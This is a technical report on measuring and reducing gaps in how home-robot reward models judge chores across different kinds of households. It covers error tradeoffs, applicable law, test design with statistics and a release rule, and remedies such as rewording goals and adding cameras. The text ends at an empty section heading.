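Suppose a reward model scores attempts from 0 to 1. Failed attempts average 0.40 both in homes with fitted kitchens and in single-room homes. Successful attempts average 0.70 in fitted kitchens but 0.60 in single rooms, perhaps because a finished job is harder to recognise on an open shelf. In each case, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. The table gives percentages.

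| Threshold (kitchens / single rooms) | Kitchens, FS | Kitchens, FF | Single rooms, FS | Single rooms, FF | Worst-group balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 / 0.55 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 30.9 | 81.2 |
| 0.55 / 0.45 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 30.9 | 6.7 | 81.2 |
| 0.55 / 0.50 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 84.1 |

With one threshold for both groups, the false-success rates always match, because failed attempts get the same scores in both, but the false-failure rates never do. Lowering the threshold in single rooms to 0.45 equalises the false-failure rates but makes false successes nearly five times as common there. The compromise in the last row gives the highest worst-group accuracy but equalises neither error rate.

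No other pair of useful thresholds would do better on both counts. If successes average μ₁ and failures μ₀, with standard deviation σ, then at any threshold

$$\Phi^{-1}(1-FS)+\Phi^{-1}(1-FF)=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma}$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The right-hand side is 3 in the kitchens and 2 in the single rooms. If both error rates were equal across the two groups, the left-hand sides would be equal too, which is impossible here. The developer could still equalise both rates by making the judge worse in the kitchens, for instance by reversing about 11% of its verdicts there at random to match the last row. That would be fair by the definition and would help nobody. Londoño and colleagues likewise warn that pursuing equalized odds can reduce performance on the main task.

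When every score in a home is lower by the same amount, as in the single room in the previous section's example, a separate threshold for that home can correct the shift. Correcting a greater overlap between the scores for successes and failures requires a better reward model or a better camera view.

### Which mistake matters for which chore

A developer who can't equalise both errors has to decide which one to keep low, and the answer depends on the chore.

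| Chore | After a false success | After a false failure | Worse mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning off a gas stove | The flame stays on | The robot checks again | False success |
| Mopping up a spill | Someone may slip | The robot mops a dry floor | False success |
| Closing the fridge | Food spoils | The robot pushes a closed door | False success |
| Washing dishes | Dirty plates go on the shelf | A second wash uses water and risks a breakage | Varies with the home |
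| Putting away glasses | A glass stays on the table | The robot handles every glass again | Usually false failure |
| Folding laundry | A shirt stays crumpled | The robot spends ten more minutes | Neither matters much |
| Bringing medicine | Someone misses a dose | Someone may get a second dose | Either can be dangerous |

For the stove, the shared threshold of 0.55 is better than the other two settings because it keeps false successes at 6.7% in both kinds of home. At that threshold, when the stove is already off, the robot rechecks it about 31% of the time in the single room, compared with 7% in the kitchen. The extra checks burden the single-room household more, but they are much less serious than a fire. For medicine, none of these error rates is acceptable, and a person should confirm the dose.

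The same mistake can also harm one household more than another, so households with equal error rates may not be harmed equally. Replacing a broken plate takes a larger share of a small income, and a family with only one cooking pot has no other to use while the robot washes it again.

### Who has a home robot now

For robots that people buy, a gap that affects poor homes harms few people at present, because early buyers are mostly wealthy. Early access to 1X's Neo costs $20,000. According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), customers booked 10,000 of them in five days in October 2025, but in April 2026 the first units were going mainly to the company's own staff for home testing. 1X promised to start customer deliveries in 2026, but searches found no confirmation that they had begun.

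Other large makers are further behind. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports a similar delay for Tesla's humanoid. *Xpeng humanoid robot makes 'ominous' public debut* (Poultney, 2026) reports that the Chinese carmaker Xpeng expects its own humanoid to reach homes in one to two years. Some robots that arrive sooner will do few chores. For example, the 88-centimetre Q1 is mainly for companionship, entertainment and development work, according to *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (China Daily, 2026).

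Renting by the hour is much cheaper. Three hours with a robot cost 148 yuan ($21.80), about the same as a regular cleaner (Hu, 2026, *China's X Square Launches Home Cleaning Robot Service in Beijing, Shenzhen*). A resident quoted in the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *China's first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* found a session for 74 yuan. At these prices, many ordinary city households could afford a visit.

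So far, though, these visits are weak evidence of harm to poorer homes. About a month after its launch, the service had received just over 400 orders, mostly from people curious about robots, such as parents who wanted their children to see one. When a reporter placed an order, a safety supervisor came with the robot. In Shenzhen, according to Xinhua (2026), a professional cleaner came too and handled the work that needed judgment. A person in the room would probably notice a false success. The service manual also limits the robot to open areas such as living rooms, dining rooms and entryways, so the service may barely apply to a family living in a single crowded room.

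The price of buying a robot may also fall quickly. NORI, an American start-up, advertises a $1,688 two-armed robot for tidying, loading dishes and folding clothes, with shipping in autumn 2026. That is less than a tenth of Neo's price, but the description is the maker's own and doesn't show how well the robot works.

Wealthy households can also have homes unlike those in a model's training data. Greene and colleagues found a gap even within the United States when they tested Airbnb pictures, and layout varies among well-paid people's homes too. The Chinese company GigaAI demonstrated its home robots in a show flat of about 150 square metres, and Shen and Du report that it planned a smaller version for compact kitchens and bathrooms. Early customers could easily include wealthy tenants in tiny flats.

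The objection is weakest when the buyer and the resident are different people. 1X hopes eventually to help elderly and disabled people, though eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* says the company is still refining those uses. GigaAI planned to start trials in the third quarter of 2026, including in homes with elderly residents and children. A care provider or landlord could afford a robot that the resident couldn't, and the resident may have little say in choosing it. Someone who can't leave their bed would also find it hard to notice if the robot reported a job it hadn't done. These are future risks, and no reports of such harm have turned up.

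People who film their chores for robot developers face a different unfairness, because they supply the data while richer households get the product. For Gao Bo, the mother in Shandong, a Neo costs about three years of pay for daily filming. Her case isn't a counterexample to the objection, since a reward model can't harm a household that has no robot. The recordings might eventually make robots work better in homes like hers.

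### What the law requires

Londoño and colleagues wrote when the EU's AI Act was still a draft. The version adopted in 2024 requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be sufficiently representative and to reflect the geographical and practical setting where the system is meant to be used. That comes fairly close to requiring tests in different kinds of home. But a product's AI generally counts as high-risk only if it has a safety role and the product needs an outside safety assessment. A reward model that confirms a gas flame is off might qualify, while one that scores tidying probably wouldn't. The rules for AI in products were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028, so the date may have changed.

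The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires makers to assess the risks of a machine's intended use and foreseeable misuse. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for injuries and damaged property if a product isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the needs of the intended users. Neither law specifies testing across household groups. A scalded child or a broken plate could lead to a claim under the directive, but a robot's failure to wash the dishes couldn't.

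US federal consumer law has no general requirement that companies test home robots in different kinds of household. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that advertises a robot for "any home" needs evidence for the claim. The Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to report products that could create a substantial hazard, but this mostly helps after something has gone wrong.

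Discrimination law gives little direct protection on the basis of income or housing type. The European Convention on Human Rights lists "property" as a ground of discrimination, but such treaties mainly bind states, not robot makers. Londoño and colleagues note that anti-discrimination statutes mostly cover employment. The EU's race equality directive of 2000 also covers goods and services, so residents might have a claim if a reward model failed mainly in homes typical of one ethnic group. This would be indirect discrimination, as when a lender's model treats applicants differently by postcode and postcode correlates with race. To show it, the residents would probably need the model's error rates for different groups of homes.

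## Testing a reward model across different households

No published test reports a reward model's errors by household, so a deployer who wants those figures has to measure them. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes how to run tests that report results separately for different groups of people.

For a home robot's judge, the procedure has eight steps:

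1. Screen the judge on existing photographs of household objects.
2. Write down which homes the robot will serve.
3. Choose a few household groups, using census or housing-survey data.
4. Set the error limits and the number of homes in a dated plan.
5. Recruit homes that played no part in training the judge or setting its threshold.
6. Record real successes and natural failures in every home.
7. Have residents and trained raters label the recordings without seeing the judge's verdicts.
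8. Score the judge for each group and apply the release rule.

Take an invented company that wants to rent out a robot for tidying and washing up in Indian cities.

### Screening on photographs

The company can start without a robot by picking out Dollar Street photographs of things its chores involve, such as stoves and beds, asking the judge's VLM to name them, and comparing the error rates across household incomes.

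If the company uses some of the photographs to adjust its prompts, it should test on photographs from other homes. The dataset's documentation, *Dollar Street Dataset* (2022), recommends keeping all of a family's pictures together when dividing the data. It also cautions that the collection began in 2014, that the families were unpaid volunteers, and that it is difficult to check whether the sample is representative.

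Testing can stop early if the reward model does badly on the photographs, because a model that can't recognise a stove is unlikely to judge correctly whether one is clean. A model that does well still needs to be tested in homes, because the photographs don't show any attempt at a task.

### Which homes, and how to group them

"Any home" is too vague to test. The company might instead write "homes in Chennai and Pune with electricity and a floor the robot can cross". Homes outside that description then count as untested.

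A company can use census data to see how common each kind of home is, so that it doesn't test only the homes that are easiest to reach. According to News On AIR's *Government notifies questions to be posed to citizens* (2026), the first phase of India's Census 2027 has 33 questions and runs between April and September 2026. Vikaspedia's *houselisting and housing census 2027 questionaire* lists questions on the floor material, the number of rooms and residents, the main source of lighting, the cooking fuel, and whether there is a kitchen and a gas connection. Several of these affect what a robot's camera records. Recruiters would have to ask about shelf doors and stove height themselves. Until the census results come out, the company can get rough proportions from an older housing survey.

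The company also has to choose between grouping homes by income and grouping them by visible features. Barocas and colleagues discuss a similar choice for face recognition, between social categories such as race and observable properties such as skin tone. Observable features are easier to check, and in a home they can help explain failures. If the reward model fails wherever people cook on the floor, an engineer knows to investigate floor cooking. But a test by features alone can't show whether the robot works less well for poorer households. The best compromise is probably to group homes by features and also ask every household for a broad income band.

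Grouping test households by layout usually works better than grouping them by country, because one country contains both fitted kitchens and single-room homes. Objects and the wording of instructions still vary by country, so a company that sells in several countries needs test homes from each.

Three yes-or-no features, three income bands and five cities make 120 combinations, so testing 60 homes for each would require 7,200. The company therefore settles on four groups: fitted kitchens, separate kitchens with open shelves, single rooms with a raised stove, and single rooms with floor-level cooking. It recruits the same number of homes for each, even if the last group is a small part of its market, because a small sample would leave that group's error rates uncertain.

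Recruiters also need variety within each group. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated test of household robots, uses 2,100 apartments chosen from a larger set of floor plans. The selection program favoured plans unlike those it had already picked and kept any one site from dominating. A recruiter could similarly accept no more than two homes from one building.

### Real homes, rebuilt rooms or simulation

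Testing in simulation costs the least per room, but the available kitchens cover a narrow range of homes. *RoboCasa* (2024) uses ten kitchen floor plans from home design and architecture magazines. *RoboCasa365* (2026) adds 50 layouts copied from homes for sale on the property website Zillow. *SimVLA* (2026) uses five layouts: island, L-shaped, peninsula, single-wall and U-shaped. Tests in these kitchens would provide little evidence of how a reward model performs in a one-room home with a stove on the floor.

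ElMallah and colleagues started from real Swiss apartments. Their automatic check rejected any plan that had no shower or bath, and any kitchen that had no fridge. Like *RoboHome*'s rule about blocked doors, this check would exclude homes that people live in if it were used outside Switzerland.

Simulated recordings are better for ranking judges than for measuring the gaps between them. In FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues found that 13 judges ranked in almost the same order on real and simulated recordings (a rank correlation of 0.95). But the judges' scores were more spread out on the real recordings, so a simulated test may hide differences that matter in use. Only two of the 14 sources were simulated, so this is fairly weak evidence about simulation in general.

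A tester can also rebuild a particular room in simulation. *PRISM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a robot's workspace. A VLM identifies the objects the task needs, the researchers find 3D models of them online or scan the objects, and software estimates each object's position and corrects it so that nothing sinks into the table. Online libraries may lack a household's own basin or stove, so a tester would probably have to scan those. The tasks in *PRISM* involve a few objects within an arm's reach, and rebuilding a whole crowded room would take much more work.

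The other option is a physical test room with movable furniture, where a tester can swap cupboard doors for open shelves in minutes. This helps testers find the causes of the reward model's errors, but the room has no children, no shopping, and no residents with preferences about where the dishes go. Release decisions should therefore be based on results from real homes.

### How many homes

With ten trials of one task, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way, according to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark. With 100 trials, the uncertainty falls to about 10 points. These figures assume independent trials, so they don't apply directly to thirty episodes in one home, which aren't independent.

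This problem arises wherever test cases come in clusters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, studied language-model tests with several questions about each passage of text. Accounting for the clusters roughly tripled one test's standard error. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, recommends treating a whole run as the statistical unit because each job depends on what earlier jobs left behind; the corresponding unit in a household test is the home.

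When planning a test, the usual correction is the design effect:

$$D=1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of episodes per home, and ρ is the within-home correlation, the share of the variation in right and wrong verdicts that comes from differences between homes. With n episodes in total and an accuracy of a, the 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{D\,a(1-a)}{n}}$$

If the judge is 80% accurate and ρ is 0.2, its true accuracy varies between homes with a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points.

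| Homes | Episodes per home | Total episodes | Design effect | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 1.0 | ±3.2 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 2.8 | ±5.4 |
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 6.8 | ±8.3 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 20.8 | ±8.0 |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 1.8 | ±6.1 |

Testing 600 episodes across 20 homes gives a margin of error of about 8 points, and spreading them across 60 homes reduces it to about 5. Running another 1,400 episodes in the same 20 homes hardly reduces the margin, and 300 episodes in 60 homes give a smaller margin than 2,000 in 20. A tester with a limited budget should therefore add homes before adding episodes.

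No published study gives a value of ρ for robot judges in homes, so the company needs a small pilot to estimate it. With 600 episodes in total, a ρ of 0.05 would give margins of ±5.0 points with 20 homes and ±3.9 points with 60. A ρ of 0.5 would give margins of ±12.6 and ±7.5 points. *HolidayFactory 1.0* warns that standard errors adjusted for clusters can be unreliable when there are few clusters, which is another reason to avoid a 20-home test.

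These margins apply to each group separately. If the company split 60 homes between its four groups, the margin would be about 11 points for each group and about 15 for the difference between two groups. It therefore needs 60 homes per group, or 240 homes and 2,400 episodes, which would take 400 hours of robot time at ten minutes per episode. This is expensive for a start-up, but small compared with the filming plans of larger companies.

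Dangerous errors need a separate calculation, because the hope is to see none at all. Suppose the judge makes no such error in n homes, with one trial in each. The highest error rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a reward model makes no errors in 60 homes, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is 4.9%. It could therefore mistake a lit gas flame for an extinguished one in about one home in 20 and still make no errors in the test. Repeating the trial ten times in each home may add little information, since a pot that hides the flame from the camera once will probably hide it every time. Bringing the limit below 1% would require testing 299 homes without an error.

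### Recording successes and natural failures

The company uses the same robot, cameras and policies in every group, and puts the cameras where customers will have them. It aims to record six successes and four failures in each home.

Failures are hard to collect when the policy is good. If the robot succeeds nine times in ten, ten attempts in each of 60 homes yield only about 60 failures. With a false-success rate of 10%, the margin of error would be nearly 8 points. Four failures per home would reduce it to about 5 points. The simplest way to get more failures is to include an earlier, less trained version of the policy, but its mistakes may be cruder than those of the finished version, so the test should include failures from both.

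Having an operator fail on purpose would be quicker than waiting for failures to happen, but Navasardyan and colleagues argue that the video can then show signs that the failure was deliberate, and that a reward model can score well by recognising those signs. They didn't measure how much this matters, but it is plausible. An operator who has been told to miss the shelf may slow down beforehand or let go at an odd moment.

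Natural failures have a different drawback, which is that many are alike. In one FailBench source, 61 of 67 failures were attempts that ran out of time. Liang, Lin and colleagues found that, without staging, robots seldom put an object in the wrong place or undid finished work, so they searched a large collection of recordings for such cases to build their contrast suites. The company can stage a few rare but important failures, such as a plate put on a neighbour's shelf, as long as it reports them separately.

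Where possible, a test set should pair each failure with a success at the same chore in the same home. Otherwise, if most failures happen in dim rooms, a reward model could score well just by marking every attempt in a dim room as a failure. Navasardyan and colleagues matched successes and failures by scene in one of their data sources.

Some chores aren't possible in every home. For example, a robot can't close a cupboard that has no door. In *HomeLoop*, only about two-thirds of the home-task combinations were possible. The company should therefore compare groups on the chores they share, or weight the results so that every group has the same mix of chores.

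A household test also needs a rule for recordings that go wrong. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a simulated test of how robots cope with changes during a task, keeps a case in the main results even if the robot never reached the point where the change would happen. Similarly, the household test should keep an episode in which a child stood in front of the camera, because this will also happen in customers' homes.

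### Who decides whether the job is done

Before the first attempt, the resident tells the tester where the dishes go and what would make the job unacceptable. The tester writes this down as a short list of requirements. After each attempt, the resident looks at the result in the room and says whether the job is done.

Two trained raters later label the video using the same list, and at least one of them should know homes of that kind. Residents know what they want and can lift a lid to check, but some will be polite to a paying visitor, or lose patience by the tenth attempt. Raters are more consistent from one home to the next but can judge only what the camera recorded. When the raters disagree with the resident, a third person reviews the case using the same list.

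The raters also mark whether the video shows enough to judge the task, as annotators did for *RRM-Bench-1K*. If it doesn't, the resident's answer is still used as the correct label, and the episode stays in the test because the robot will have to act on such views. But the company should count errors on these episodes separately, because a second camera may fix them when a better model can't.

Wrong labels can create a gap where none exists. Suppose the judge is wrong about 10% of episodes in both fitted kitchens and single rooms. The raters make no mistakes in the kitchens but mislabel 10% of the single-room videos, independently of the judge. The judge's apparent error rate in the single rooms is then

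$$0.10\times0.90+0.90\times0.10=0.18$$

The test would report 10% in one group and 18% in the other, even though the judge is equally good in both. It can also miss real errors when the raters and the judge make the same mistake. Barocas and colleagues warn that a test is meaningless when labels are wrong and nobody knows which ones or how.

### Changing one thing at a time

If the judge does worse in single rooms, the company will want to know why. GPT-5's results on recordings from Austin and Tokyo couldn't show the cause of such a difference, because the robot, camera, task and place all differed. In a paired test, the same robot attempts the same task with the same camera, and the tester changes only one feature of the room or one object. Comparing the two results isolates the effect of that change.

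For example, the robot puts dishes in a cupboard in each of 60 homes. The tester takes the doors off and the robot does it again, with the order reversed in half the homes in case the light changes during the visit. Suppose the robot succeeds every time, so the right verdict is always "done". These are invented results:

| Judge's verdicts in the two attempts | Homes |
|---|---|
| Right both times | 38 |
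| Right only with doors | 12 |
| Right only without doors | 2 |
| Wrong both times | 8 |

Accuracy falls from 83% to 67%. The exact McNemar test looks only at the 14 homes where removing the doors changed whether the judge was right. If the doors made no difference, each of these homes would be equally likely to fall on either side. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 is

$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{14}{k}\Big/2^{14}\approx0.013$$

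If the same two accuracies came from separate sets of 60 homes, the p-value would be about 0.04. This is weaker evidence because differences between the homes would add noise. Miller recommends paired comparisons of language models for the same reason.

If the company tests several features, it has to allow for the greater chance that at least one result is a fluke. *LIBERO-MAX* uses the exact McNemar test on 8,000 pairs for each policy and applies the Holm correction when it compares policies. With that correction, a company testing six features needs its smallest p-value to be below 0.05/6, or about 0.008, and the result for the doors would no longer be statistically significant.

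Some changes to a room also change the camera's view, as when a basin moves from a worktop to the floor. In a rebuilt room, the tester can vary the two separately by moving the camera. These accuracies are also invented:

| Basin | Camera from the side | Camera from above |
|---|---|---|
| On a worktop | 92% | 88% |
| On the floor | 84% | 68% |

Changing only the camera lowers the score by 4 points and changing only the basin's position lowers it by 8, but changing both lowers it by 24, so half of that loss appears only when both change. Barocas and colleagues give a real example in which poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test in good light would miss the difference.

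Paired tests work better for successes than for natural failures, because nobody can make a robot slip in exactly the same way twice. For failures, the tester can instead recreate the final scene in both versions of the room, for example by leaving the same dirty plate in each. Staging is less of a problem in a paired test because any signs of it appear in both versions.

The nearest published experiment is in *HomeLoop*, where ElMallah and colleagues had one VLM, Gemma 4, control the same simulated robot in their main house and in ten further homes. In the further homes, Gemma passed 42.0% of 174 combinations of home and task. It would have passed 60.3% if it had done as well on each task as in the main house. It failed 40 combinations whose task it had passed in the main house, and passed eight whose task it had failed there. A scripted program with access to the simulator's data completed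 all 174, so none was impossible. In the main house, Gemma correctly left the stove on while a resident was cooking, but it switched the stove off in seven of the eight further homes with that task.

In this experiment, the VLM decided what the robot should do and did not score videos, so the results don't measure a reward model's errors. Gemma also attempted each task only once in each further home, and the comparison repeatedly uses the same 20 main-house results. Still, the results are reasonable evidence that a change of home can matter even when the robot and the task stay the same. All ten homes came from Swiss floor plans.

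### Scoring and the release rule

In its dated plan, the company sets limits of 15% for false successes and 20% for false failures on ordinary chores. It calculates a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound for each rate in each group, and a group passes if each bound is within its limit. The figures below are invented and use a within-home correlation of 0.2.

| Household group | False successes | Upper bound | False failures | Upper bound | Result |
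|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted kitchen | 14 of 240 (5.8%) | 9.0% | 25 of 360 (6.9%) | 10.1% | Pass |
| Separate kitchen, open shelves | 19 of 240 (7.9%) | 11.5% | 36 of 360 (10.0%) | 13.7% | Pass |
| Single room, raised stove | 22 of 240 (9.2%) | 13.0% | 47 of 360 (13.1%) | 17.2% | Pass |
| Single room, floor-level cooking | 58 of 240 (24.2%) | 29.9% | 50 of 360 (13.9%) | 18.1% | Fail |
| All homes | 113 of 960 (11.8%) | 13.9% | 158 of 1,440 (11.0%) | 12.9% | Would pass |

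Taken together, the homes meet both limits, with a balanced accuracy of 89%, but in the last group the judge accepts almost a quarter of unfinished jobs as done. Weighting by market share would hide this even more. If the four groups made up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of customers, the average false-success rate would be only 9.0%. Grouping by city would also hide it. If the company had split the same homes between Chennai and Pune, with equal numbers of each layout, both cities would have had a rate of about 11.8% and an upper bound just under 15%.

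A release rule for this company could read:

- The company releases the judge to a household group only if both upper bounds for that group are within the limits. A good average doesn't make up for a failed group.
- A group with fewer than 60 homes counts as untested.
- The judge is never the only check on a gas flame, medicine or anything else that could injure someone. A clean record in 60 homes doesn't change this.
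- A pass covers the tested model, threshold and camera positions. If the company changes any of them, it repeats the test.

Under this rule, the company could use the judge in the first three groups. In the fourth, it could withhold the robot or have a person confirm every job, but these households would then either go without the robot or have more work to do.

The rule puts the burden of proof on the company. Many tests instead treat a product as fair unless they find a statistically significant difference between groups. This favors companies that run small tests, because few differences are significant when there are few homes. The rule uses upper bounds, so testing in fewer homes makes it harder to pass. For example, if a group's true false-success rate is 8%, the judge would meet the 15% limit about nine times in ten with 240 failures from 60 homes, but only about two times in three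 with 240 failures from 20 homes. Some adequate judges will fail. Even with 60 homes, a judge with a true rate of 12% would pass only about one time in three.

The company should explain the figures it reports. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recommend that robot researchers describe the experimental conditions, use several measures and a statistical analysis, and describe how the robot failed. Barocas and colleagues favour error rates over accuracy, because readers barely notice differences between numbers close to 100%. A fall in accuracy from 98% to 96% looks trivial but doubles the number of mistakes. They also point out that people may trust an outside tester more than the developer, although an outsider may have less money and less access to the system.

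### What can spoil the test

| Problem | Effect on the result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Staged failures | The judge may look better than it is | It catches far more staged failures than natural ones |
| Raters who don't know the local objects | Errors appear or disappear in one group | Residents overturn more labels in that group |
| Too few failures | The false-success rate is almost unknown | The upper bound is far above the measured rate |
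| Groups chosen after seeing the results | Chance differences look real, or a real one vanishes into a larger group | The groups aren't in the dated plan |
| Privacy limits on filming | The most crowded homes and hours are missing | Refusals are more common in some groups |

The fourth problem arises when an analyst who already has the results uses the recordings to compare homes by traits such as floor colour, family size or the age of the fridge. If 20 such comparisons are independent and none reflects a real difference, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory tests, which check a hypothesis stated in advance, from exploratory ones, which look for patterns. Exploring is worthwhile, but before acting on a pattern, the company should check that it also appears in new homes.

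Families who live in a single room can't keep the bed out of view, so they have more reason to refuse recording on privacy grounds. Those who agree may tidy up first or ask the tester to leave before the children come home. The recordings would then show calmer, emptier rooms than the robot will work in. Masking people in the video may persuade more families to take part, but it changes the reward model's input, so the test is fair only if the finished product masks them too.

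Deleting the videos after labelling protects the family, but the company then can't test its next judge on the same episodes. It could ask for separate consent to the test and to storage, and let families withdraw their recordings later, as people can with their pictures in Dollar Street. Families should also be paid properly. Barocas and colleagues note that this kind of data collection can burden already disadvantaged groups more, and in this test the households that the judge serves worst would have to let strangers film their only room.

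## Reducing the gap before and after a robot enters a home

In the invented test, the judge failed in one household group, single-room homes where people cook at floor level. The company could improve this in several ways, listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Searches found no test of any of them on robot judges across household groups, so the evidence comes from photographs, laboratories and simulation.

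| Remedy | What it can fix | Main price |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the goal | Instructions that assume one kind of home | An afternoon, and perhaps some accuracy in other homes |
| A threshold for each home | Scores that are all too low or too high | A few labelled episodes per home |
| A second camera | Results that the first camera can't see | Hardware and privacy |
| Demonstrations by the resident | Chores a household does its own way | Several demonstrations and hours of computing per task |
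| A threshold with an error limit | An unknown error rate | Labelled episodes from dozens of similar homes |
| Asking the resident | Doubtful cases | Regular interruptions |
| Training on the missing homes | Unfamiliar objects and layouts | Months of filming, and possible losses elsewhere |
| Not deploying | Harm from wrong verdicts | The household goes without |

### Describing what things are for

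*Culture Affordance Atlas* tests function wording, which describes an object by its use. For example, "bed" becomes "object that provides a place to sleep", which fits a straw mat equally well. GPT-4o wrote such descriptions for 270 Dollar Street labels. Twenty-one people in seven countries checked a sample and accepted 90% of the descriptions as accurate for the pictures.

The researchers then measured recall, the share of a label's pictures that a model finds. Function wording narrowed the recall gap between the richer and poorer halves of the pictures by a median of 6 percentage points for CLIP and 11 for a SigLIP 2 encoder. The SigLIP 2 result is more relevant to robots because RoboReward's frozen encoder is from the same family. But *Culture Affordance Atlas* also reports lower overall recall with this wording, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the models did worse on pictures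 from richer homes.

Some descriptions found the wrong objects. "An object that cleans dishes and utensils" was meant to find dishwashers but found cooking utensils, probably because CLIP responds more to single nouns than to the whole sentence. Combining the name and the function ("A dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils") worked better. Recall rose markedly in poorer homes and fell slightly in richer ones.

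The project also identified the object in each picture and compared it with Dollar Street's label. On average, 38.25% of a label's pictures didn't match, far more than the roughly 9% of labels that people disputed in the earlier study. This is perhaps because a person may accept a straw mat as a bed, while this comparison counts it as a mismatch. The figure is approximate because a language model made the comparison, but it strengthens the suspicion that labels cause part of the income gap.

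Rare objects are often missing from datasets' label lists. The researchers checked seven such lists for the 100 least common objects in their relabelled data. Open Images, which has almost 20,000 labels, included 61, ImageNet included 8 and GeoDE included none. Thirty-four were in none of the seven lists, including the clay stove, charcoal stove, clay pot and washboard. This count somewhat exaggerates the problem, since the 34 also include LED lights and laundry pods, and a dataset may label a charcoal stove as "stove".

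The dishes goal, "clean dishes put away in a kitchen", assumes a kitchen, and "away" suggests out of sight. For a VLM that answers questions, the company could replace it with:

> The washed plates, bowls and cups are out of the basin or rack and in the place where this household keeps them for the next meal. That place may be an open shelf.

This version keeps the object names, adds the purpose and doesn't require a door. CLIP probably needs something shorter, such as "washed dishes stored for the next meal", because the word "basin" could raise the score of a picture with a full basin. Neither version identifies the right shelf, so the resident still has to specify it.

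The company should test any new wording before using it. Chen didn't check how RoboJev responds to rephrased instructions, but describes sensitivity to wording as a known weakness of such reward models. Demo2Reward automates the search for a wording. Cropping the video is another inexpensive change to the judge's input.

### Naming the country or the income

Another option is to tell the model where a picture was taken. In *Uplifting Lower-Income Data*, Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2024) added endings such as "from Cameroon" to Dollar Street prompts for a multilingual model. Adding the country's name raised recall for pictures from lower-income homes in 38 of 42 countries. The table shows the change in recall, in percentage points, by household income.

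| Change to the prompt | Poorest | Lower-middle | Upper-middle | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a low-income country | +9.7 | −5.3 | −20.6 | −22.5 |
| "A poor country" or similar | +7.2 | −2.0 | −13.1 | −15.7 |
| Translation out of English | −2.2 | −4.9 | −7.8 | −7.5 |

The gains in the poorest homes come with larger losses in richer ones. A company that added "in Kenya" to every prompt in Nairobi might improve the judge in single rooms and make it worse in serviced apartments. The company could change the prompt only in some homes, but doing this by income would mean asking families what they earn and then describing the poorer families' homes to the model as poor.

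A more basic problem, as with the earlier retrieval results, is that the test ranks pictures from all homes together. If adding "in Kenya" raises the scores of finished and unfinished jobs in one home equally, the reward model is no better at telling them apart. The gains are therefore weaker evidence for robots than their size suggests.

Residents will give instructions in their own languages, but for pictures from lower-income households, English prompts worked better than local-language ones in 35 of 39 countries. Nwatu and colleagues expect this to change as multilingual models improve, but a company should test its reward model in the languages its customers speak.

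### A threshold for each home

When every score is too low by the same amount, lowering the threshold can compensate. Chen suggests using labelled examples from a new setting to choose the threshold there.

A handful of episodes gives only a rough idea of the right threshold. A standard compromise is to start with the threshold for similar homes and move it part of the way. If the successes in a new home average d points lower than usual, and the resident has labelled n of them, the company lowers the threshold by

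$$\frac{n}{n+k}\,d,\qquad k=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

Here σ is the spread of scores within a home and τ is the spread of average scores between homes. Suppose σ is 0.10 and τ is 0.05, so k is 4. Suppose also that successes in the new home score 0.10 too low on average. A threshold of 0.55 then drops to 0.50 after four labelled successes and to 0.47 after 16.

This works only if failures also score lower than usual. In the earlier example, failures averaged 0.40 in both kinds of home, so a threshold of 0.47 would accept 24% of failures in the single room. The resident therefore needs to label some failures too, including at least one that looks nearly finished.

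### A second camera

Changing the threshold doesn't help if the camera can't see the result. In *RRM-Bench-1K*, extra views helped the evaluators designed to use them. *Grounded World Model* (2026) describes a robot planner that scores possible movements against the instruction. Averaging the scores from two cameras corrected a mistake made from one view, and the planner then succeeded in all 70 simulated trials.

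A second view doesn't always help, though, and the evidence on where to put the camera conflicts. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), robots learned ten simple simulated tasks with rewards from GPT-5 and Gemini. They did better with an outside camera alone than when a wrist camera was added, where the gripper often fills the picture. In *ROVER* (2025), the wrist camera worked best, and fixed side cameras did worse, probably because something blocked their view. The best position seems to depend on the task and the model, so the company has to test it for each chore.

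Google's own tests don't show what another camera adds, because *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports success detection from one view and from several on different examples. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a later model that uses raw video instead of snapshots to catch failures during a task.

The reward model also needs frames showing how the robot did the task, and extra views of the final scene can't replace them. In unseen laboratories, RoboJev ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time with its usual frames, but 78% of the time with only the final frame from each camera.

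A second camera also costs some privacy, though less if it points straight down at the basin and shelf.

### Demonstrations by the resident

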